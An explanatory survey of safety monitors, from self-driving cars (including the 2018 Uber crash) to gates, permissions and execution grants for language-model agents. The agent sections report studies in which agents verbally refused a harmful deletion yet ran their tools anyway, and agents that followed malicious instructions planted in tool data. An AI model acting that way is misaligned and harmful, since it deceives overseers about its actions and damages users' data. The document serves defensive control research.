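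A third trusted counter would let the trusted channels determine the state by themselves, so the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six phone channels. The attacker also needs an accurate model of the network. A 1% error in that model made the false readings detectable in 92% of trials.

### Guards that need learned perception

Some guards don't need learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation software, which engineers can verify, can check the drone's position and turn it back. A guard for a self-driving car is harder to build because it has to find pedestrians.

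If the guard uses the same list of objects as the planner, both will miss a pedestrian who isn't on it. A guard with its own learned perception might find the pedestrian, but engineers can't verify that software either, and when the two lists disagree, it may be unclear which is right. Radar-based emergency braking is easier to verify, but it brakes hard and late. It also deals mainly with collisions straight ahead, while a study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories.

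They propose combining the approaches in layers. Nuclear power stations already do this, with a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within an envelope, and a shutdown system as a last resort. A self-driving car could have:

1. Main driving software that uses learned perception.
2. A safety layer that checks the planned actions against a model of the surroundings, built by several different perception programs.
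3. A conventionally engineered backup that brakes in an emergency.

For example, the main software might identify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. The safety layer could avoid this by changing lanes earlier.

The safety argument depends on the backup, so engineers don't have to prove that the other layers fail independently. The safety layer only has to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate. If the main software makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours and the safety layer corrects 95% of these mistakes, the backup acts about once every 2,000 hours. But both other layers have failed in those situations, so the backup may perform worse in them than in ordinary tests.

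Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, each designed for a micro-ODD, a narrow operating region of the kind Koopman and colleagues proposed. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras that look farther ahead could control speed on a motorway. The car would also need a trustworthy way to recognise which region it is in.

They also favour perception software that predicts what each sensor should measure next and treats a large error as a warning. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, the software can assume that an undetected vehicle is blocking the view and respond cautiously. However, software that cannot detect white trucks against clouds would neither predict nor find one, so it would give no warning.

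### Evidence that a simple monitor can check

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks a certificate instead of interpreting the scene itself. The main system has to supply the certificate, which contains the proposed action and sensor data showing that the action is safe. The sensor signs its data digitally, so the main system can select readings but can't invent them.

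Engineers want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions. The design addresses a conflict between these goals. In falling snow, a simple lidar monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection stops the car constantly. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the laser points are close, it can miss a nearby motorcycle that accounts for fewer. Adding a program that recognises snowflakes would solve this but make the monitor harder to verify.

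In Certified Control, the main system filters out the snow and sends the remaining points. The monitor makes three checks:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points extend to all four edges of a rectangle across the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set size.

Suppose the main system fails to recognise a pedestrian standing in the lane. If it includes the laser points from the pedestrian, the certificate fails because those points are too close. If it removes them as snow, they leave a gap, and the certificate also fails if the pedestrian is taller and wider than the largest allowed gap.

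The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When they made the main system filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificate, including its libraries. The team proved the monitor's code correct by hand.

The same rule would have exposed the problem with the forklift's forks in the warehouse. A laser that scans only at 20 cm above the floor can't supply points down to the floor, so the robot could not have produced a valid certificate for a lane that starts at floor level.

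| Design | Response when the main perception misses a pedestrian in the lane |
|---|---|
| Guard that uses the same object list | Passes the command |
| Guard with separate learned perception | Brakes if it detects the pedestrian, but may fail on the same difficult case |
| Layers with a conventional backup | Brakes at the latest when the backup detects an obstruction, which may be too late to avoid a collision |
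| Certified Control | Rejects the command if the pedestrian leaves a large enough gap or a point that is too close |

Certified Control gives the strongest guarantee in the table, but only for a narrow property. The lidar certificate doesn't predict whether someone beside the lane is about to step into it. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss tall, thin obstacles. A bug in the main system can cause a needless stop on an empty road, because the monitor rejects a badly prepared certificate even when the action is safe. A planner that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to supply suitable evidence.

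A signed measurement can still be wrong, as Al-Eryani notes about authenticated channels in general. If a knock tilts the lidar up by 5°, its beams pass almost 90 cm higher than expected at a distance of 10 m. The data would still carry valid signatures, but the beams could all pass over a child's head.

The two proposals are compatible because a certificate check could serve as the backup in Bloomfield and Rushby's layers. The car would still need the safety layer to anticipate people who haven't yet entered its lane.

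### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's self-driving system and one human operator. According to the NTSB's final report, the system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a check that the components were running would probably have found nothing wrong.

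| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changed repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | The system placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It recognised that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second |
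| 0.2 s | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept failing to predict that she was crossing. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A guard that treated every object as a possible obstacle, whatever its type, might have reacted sooner.

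Uber had added the one-second pause because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system gave no alert. After the pause, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would just make the impact less severe.

According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began, and it travelled almost 19 m during the pause. Stopping within 22 m would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s². Uber's software allowed only 7 m/s², although police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road.

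The software also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² each second. Under both limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised this second limit to 20 m/s² each second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. These estimates exclude any delay in the brakes themselves.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving system was active. Uber's early explanation was that this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune, 2018). According to the final report, Uber disabled the braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

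Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The factory system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace. But in a separate track test with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard XC90 also avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

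With both kinds of emergency braking unavailable, protection depended on a single operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car about five months earlier. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action could be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected, but concluded that Uber had removed layers of protection without adequately replacing them.

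Uber later changed its radar frequency and kept the factory braking active. It worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority in which circumstances, and it removed the one-second pause. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence of how often they would occur at 45 mph.

### Two safeguards and one set of brakes

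The Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands (arbitration). One common rule is to obey the strictest command, which works for speed limits, but steering has no strictest direction. If one safeguard steers left around a person and another steers right, averaging the commands sends the car straight toward the person.

Even compatible commands can together require more grip than the tyres have. Suppose a car's tyres can provide at most 1 g of acceleration in any direction. If the backup brakes at 0.9 g for the cardboard box, only √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 g is left for the safety layer's lane change. The car may then be unable to complete either manoeuvre as planned.

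A watchdog can also interrupt a recovery. Suppose the warehouse robot starts braking from 2 m/s because a person has stepped in front of it. The extra computation delays the planner's heartbeats, and half a second later the watchdog resets the computer while the robot is still moving at 1 m/s. If the reset releases the brakes, the robot rolls 10 m during its 10-second reboot.

A two-stage watchdog avoids this, because its brakes work without the computer and the reset comes only after the robot has had time to stop.

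### How false stops add up

Every monitor that can stop the robot adds its own false alarms. If five monitors each cause one false stop per 100 hours, the robot has one about every 20 hours. A warehouse with 100 such robots has one every 12 minutes. To bring each robot back to one false stop per 100 hours, each monitor could cause only one per 500 hours.

If a real hazard requires a stop once in 1,000 hours, about 50 of every 51 stops are false. Staff may then give up investigating stops, or switch off the monitor that seems to cause the most false ones. If 5% of the two monitors' failures share a cause, disabling one monitor raises the rate of missed hazards from about one in 20,000 to one in 1,000. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system worried that pilots would react the same way, and Uber's engineers responded to false alarms similarly when they added the braking pause.

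Requiring both monitors to agree before the robot stops would remove most false alarms, but the robot would then fail to stop for a hazard if either monitor missed it. The miss rate would rise to about one in 500, which is higher than with a single monitor. Designers can require agreement for a full stop but let either monitor alone slow the robot, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

### What the designers have to specify

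The specification needs to rank every pair of responses that can conflict, including resets. For the warehouse robot, braking for a person could take priority over clearing a fire exit, and both could take priority over a reset. The specification also has to define when a lower-priority response may resume.

Each response also needs a deadline that covers the whole path from sensor to brakes, and even the slowest response has to meet it. The robot's reaction time of 0.15 s might consist of 0.05 s for the scan, 0.05 s until the next check, 0.02 s for arbitration and 0.03 s for the brakes. Adding a one-second confirmation pause like Uber's would increase the stopping distance at full speed from 1.3 m to 3.3 m.

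To check that safeguards are independent, designers can list the sensors, clocks, power supplies, maps and assumptions each one depends on, then look for entries that appear more than once. They can test the physical entries by disabling them one at a time and checking which safeguards still work. They need to check an assumption such as "the brakes reach 2 m/s²" by measurement. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that force limits and collision protection stay independent of the model that plans the task, which should not be able to override them.

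Someone also has to check the monitor. A watchdog can show that the monitor is running, but a test with a known answer gives better evidence that it works. For example, the robot could measure the distance to a fixed target 50 cm from its charger every morning, and the monitor should then refuse a command to drive into the target. If the monitor breaks once every 1,000 days on average and is tested daily, each failure goes unnoticed for about half a day, so the monitor is broken without anyone knowing 0.05% of the time. Monthly testing raises this to 1.5%.

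People who act as monitors need checking too. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, it installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The chime can correct a habit of looking away, but it may come too late for the hazard ahead, because a car at 25 mph travels about 34 m in three seconds.

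## The same checks for software agents

Researchers have begun to adapt these safeguards to language models that work as software agents, calling tools, changing files and operating infrastructure. For example, an agent might maintain an online shop's customer database by making backups, rebuilding indexes and deleting old records. It might then propose to delete the records of 40,000 customers who have ordered nothing for seven years.

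| Question | What could answer it | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the process running? | A watchdog that receives the agent's heartbeats | An agent that keeps repeating finished work |
| Which mode applies? | A supervisor that sets the agent's permissions, such as read-only | A harmful command within those permissions |
| Is this command allowed? | A gate that checks each command before it runs | A harm that no rule describes |
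| Must something else take over? | A monitor that can suspend the agent and call an operator | Damage that continues until the operator arrives |
| Is the command right, given what the data are for? | A check of who asked for it and who still needs the records | A need that nobody recorded |

### Running without making progress

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models four small tasks of at most ten turns each. One task was to calculate an average profit from a file. In one run, the agent found the right answer early, then kept rereading the file and repeating the calculation until it ran out of turns. A heartbeat watchdog would not detect this, because the process is still running.

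The researchers flag an agent that makes the same call three times in a row. This rule would be too simple for the database agent, since checking every minute whether a backup has finished also means repeating the same call. A better progress timer would test whether the backup is advancing.

The agents' statements were poor evidence of what they would do. When the task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun", six of the seven models refused in their replies, but four of those six used their tools anyway. A monitor therefore has to check the commands themselves. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and ran each model once per task in each test setting, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents.

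Yu and colleagues propose a supervision layer that compares actions with earlier refusals, tracks progress and can end a run. They replayed part of its detection logic on their logs, and it flagged every unsafe command that had followed a refusal. A replay can't show what the agents would have done next if the layer had stopped those commands.

### Modes and permissions

In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), supervisors enforce budgets, rules for escalating problems and criteria for ending a run. The database agent could be read-only during the day and allowed to delete up to 50,000 rows at night. With Ramaswamy and Wang's finer "gears", it could also lose permission to delete records but still suggest deletions.

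The database can enforce read-only access without relying on the agent. But an agent with read-only access could still do harm, for example by sending customers' addresses to the wrong person. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) that a safe mode needs its own list of permitted actions and its own rules for entering and leaving it.

### Which rules a gate can guarantee

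In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray studies a gate that checks each command before it takes effect. The gate must never let a violation through or change a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can meet these requirements if and only if both the rule is a safety property, as in Schneider's result, and the gate can detect every violation from its memory and the facts available to it.

The rule "Delete at most 50,000 rows a day" meets these conditions because the gate can keep a running total. If the agent has already deleted 30,000 rows today, the gate blocks the new command, which would bring the total to 70,000. "Change nothing after the owner revokes access" is even easier to check, since the gate only has to record whether the owner has revoked it.

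The gate could also replace the command with one that deletes only 20,000 rows. This may save some useful work, but as with Schneider's monitors, it doesn't let a gate guarantee more rules.

A monitor that can delay commands can enforce some rules that a gate, which can only allow or block them, can't. One example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have come. A monitor can enforce the rule if it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A database transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, can hold back its own changes in the same way, but not an email the agent has already sent.

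Ray also shows that the rules themselves can't always be checked. If the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether those rules would ever block anything. A program can do this for a simpler language in which counters only go up. Daily caps can be written in the simpler language if each day gets a new counter.

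### Judges that make mistakes

These guarantees assume that the gate has the right facts. It can count rows reliably, but to decide whether an export contains personal data it may need another language model as a judge. For a fixed stream of commands, each judge's scores limit how well the gate can trade off missed violations against needless blocks, however it uses those scores.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the calibration method made every judge block everything, because it had too few harmful examples to set a threshold. With a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

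Longer tasks require more examples of violations. If the database agent issues 20 commands and the risk for the whole task may be at most 5%, Ray's step-by-step method allows a miss rate of 0.25% per command. With fewer than 399 examples, it has to block every command. The guarantee is an average over many tasks and holds only if future violations resemble the examples.

### What logs without a gate can't reveal

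Blocking a command can change what the agent does next. Suppose two database agents behave identically without a gate. When a gate blocks a harmful deletion, one agent gives up and the other proposes a different harmful command. The second agent needs more blocking, which brings more risk of stopping useful work, but logs recorded without the gate can't distinguish the two. Ray proves that no analysis of such logs and the judge's scores can always determine how much blocking an agent needs to be safe, so engineers have to run the agent with the gate on to find out.

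Ray did this with a small agent that worked on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some of the data it read contained malicious instructions. Each row of the table covers 949 runs:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, while the lenient gate's smaller effect could be due to chance. In the 560 office runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate still cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

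In a second test with 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes these five to blocks that led the agent to act differently. Some may instead be due to random variation, since repeated runs didn't give exactly the same results.

### Permission for one exact action

A gate's approval can go out of date before the command runs, as with the conveyor in D'Agati and colleagues' study. Wu and colleagues propose an "execution grant", a permission that covers one exact action and works once. For the database it might work like this:

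1. An authorised person states the intent: delete inactive customers, at most 50,000 of them, by Friday.
2. The agent turns this into one complete command, including the exact list of records.
3. A checker compares the command with the intent and two policies. The root policy sets fixed limits. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any.
4. The checker also tests the required evidence, such as proof of a recent backup. Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory doesn't count.
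5. If everything passes, the system can issue a grant for that command.
6. When the agent uses the grant, the system checks the conditions again, marks the grant as used and runs the command, all as one indivisible step.

If the agent adds a customer to the list after step 5, the grant no longer matches the command. A new policy version or an expired backup record also invalidates the grant.

The basic version invalidates a grant if any of the recorded context changes. In the paper's payment example, that context includes a version number for the account's ledger, so an unrelated payment that changes this number would invalidate the grant even if the account still held enough money. As with the conveyor's counter, designers would have to record only the facts that matter to each command.

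Separate approvals can also conflict. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that spend money at the same time and together exceed a $100,000 budget. Two agents could also each take one of two database servers offline after checking that the other was running. The paper's remedy is a coordinating agent that sees the whole state and rules on both proposals. Grants would prevent the server conflict only if both depended on the same up-to-date record of which servers were running.

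Wu and colleagues tested a small program for one type of payment. It gave the expected result in 34 fixed cases and in 15 checks of how grants are issued, used and revoked. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant led to exactly one payment. The program also gave the correct result in another 100 races between using a grant and revoking it.

These tests show that the rules can run as a program. The program kept its grants in memory and used a lock to order competing requests, which is much easier than coordinating several databases. Wu and colleagues don't claim that the stated intent matches what the person meant, that the evidence is true, or that every command passes through the check.

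### A bound on unobserved risk

An agent can have permission for every command and still become unsafe as its behaviour changes. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose to allow an action x only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε

S is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, and ε is a safety margin. The other three terms estimate risks that a check of one action can't detect:

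- U covers drift, such as a change in how often the agent uses each tool.
- SB covers unequal treatment of different groups of people.
- RG covers actions that look harmless alone but are harmful as a sequence.

Their program, RiskGate, runs separate checks instead of adding up these terms for each decision, and any check can block the action. In one worked example, an agent tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each below the $5,000 limit for a second approval. The drift measure stays around 0.002 bits, far below its alarm threshold of 0.085, but the sequence check blocks the fifth transfer because it would bring the total to $24,000. A similar check could stop the database agent from exporting the whole customer list in five parts.

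RiskGate also combines its measures of drift, fairness and stability into one index and predicts when the index will reach zero. In an example with a loan agent, the index is

0.5 × 0.960 + 0.3 × 0.376 + 0.2 × 0.833 ≈ 0.76

and falls by 0.000624 per operation, which leaves about 1,219 operations. But only the fairness measure is falling, and it reaches its own limit after about 181. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast "conservative", although it overestimates the remaining time almost sevenfold. RiskGate also tracks each measure separately, and in the example it responds to the growing unfairness before the limit is reached. The separate measures are therefore the ones to use for a warning.

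RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten its limits but not loosen them, so a person has to loosen any that become too strict. Its last resort is to stop the agent and hand control to people, and the model doesn't cover what happens next.

The evidence so far consists of calculations with assumed values. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates or false alarms, and they conjecture that three terms cover the known failures. Their "bound" is an estimate from limited data, so the true risk could exceed it. Their argument that no check can undo another's block also omits the case where a check hangs, for instance while waiting for a database. Such a check needs its own watchdog, which should block the command when time runs out.

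### What the data are for

Suppose the shop is being sued, and some of the 40,000 customers are witnesses. The agent is running in the right mode, the deletion is within the daily cap, and a valid grant covers it. The command is still wrong, because the court needs those customers' records. Designers could require evidence that no lawsuit involves the data, but someone has to anticipate the problem, and the legal department has to keep a list of the data involved up to date.

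The source of a command matters too. Ray built 123 pairs of cases, with the same command and instruction in both cases of a pair. The instruction came from the user in one case and from text returned by a tool, which had no authority to give orders, in the other. A judge given only the command could not distinguish the two. With the context included, a small judge scored the unauthorised case as riskier in only 15 pairs and gave both cases the same score in the other 108. A larger judge scored the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. This shows that a judge can use information about the source of an instruction, but not that it would recognise the mistake if an authorised user ordered the wrong records to be deleted.

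### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Moving a robot 10 cm closer to a wall usually makes it only slightly less safe, so engineers can calculate its distance to the boundary and act before it gets there. Database commands generally have no such distance. A command that deletes one customer and a command that deletes all of them may differ by a single missing condition. Some quantities do have a margin, such as free disk space or the rows left under a daily cap, and a gate can slow the agent down as that margin shrinks.

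The database agent also has nothing equivalent to a simple program that brakes. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of industrial advice from language models, follows the Simplex architecture in separating an untrusted proposer from an independent check, but doesn't claim the architecture's formal guarantees. Yu and colleagues call adapting such safety methods to language-model agents an open question.

If the fallback is to suspend the agent, someone may still need to do its work. For example, when log files grow by 5 GB an hour and the disk has 100 GB free, an operator has 20 hours to take over before the database runs out of space.

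*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement is enough for such agents, however carefully engineers build it, and that testing alone can't establish that the agents are safe, because designers can't list every possible failure in advance. Adding layers can help, but all of them may still miss a failure nobody listed.

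Stopping halfway can be harmful too. Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked command has no effect on the outside world, which is reasonable for one command but not always for a series. Suppose the agent moves old customer records to an archive in a second database. If a gate stops it after it deletes a batch from the first database but before the second saves the copy, those records are lost. If the agent copies first and deletes later, a stop between the two steps leaves two copies, which is usually safer. Within one database, a transaction can undo unfinished changes, but while open it may prevent other users from changing the same records.

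A gate can reduce this problem by requiring, before the first step, a tested way to undo the work, much as Black-Box Simplex requires a complete safe plan before it passes a command. Wu and colleagues list readiness to undo a change as one condition that a grant for infrastructure work could require. But undoing the work can become unsafe as the work continues. For example, once the shop has taken 500 new orders, restoring last night's backup would erase them.
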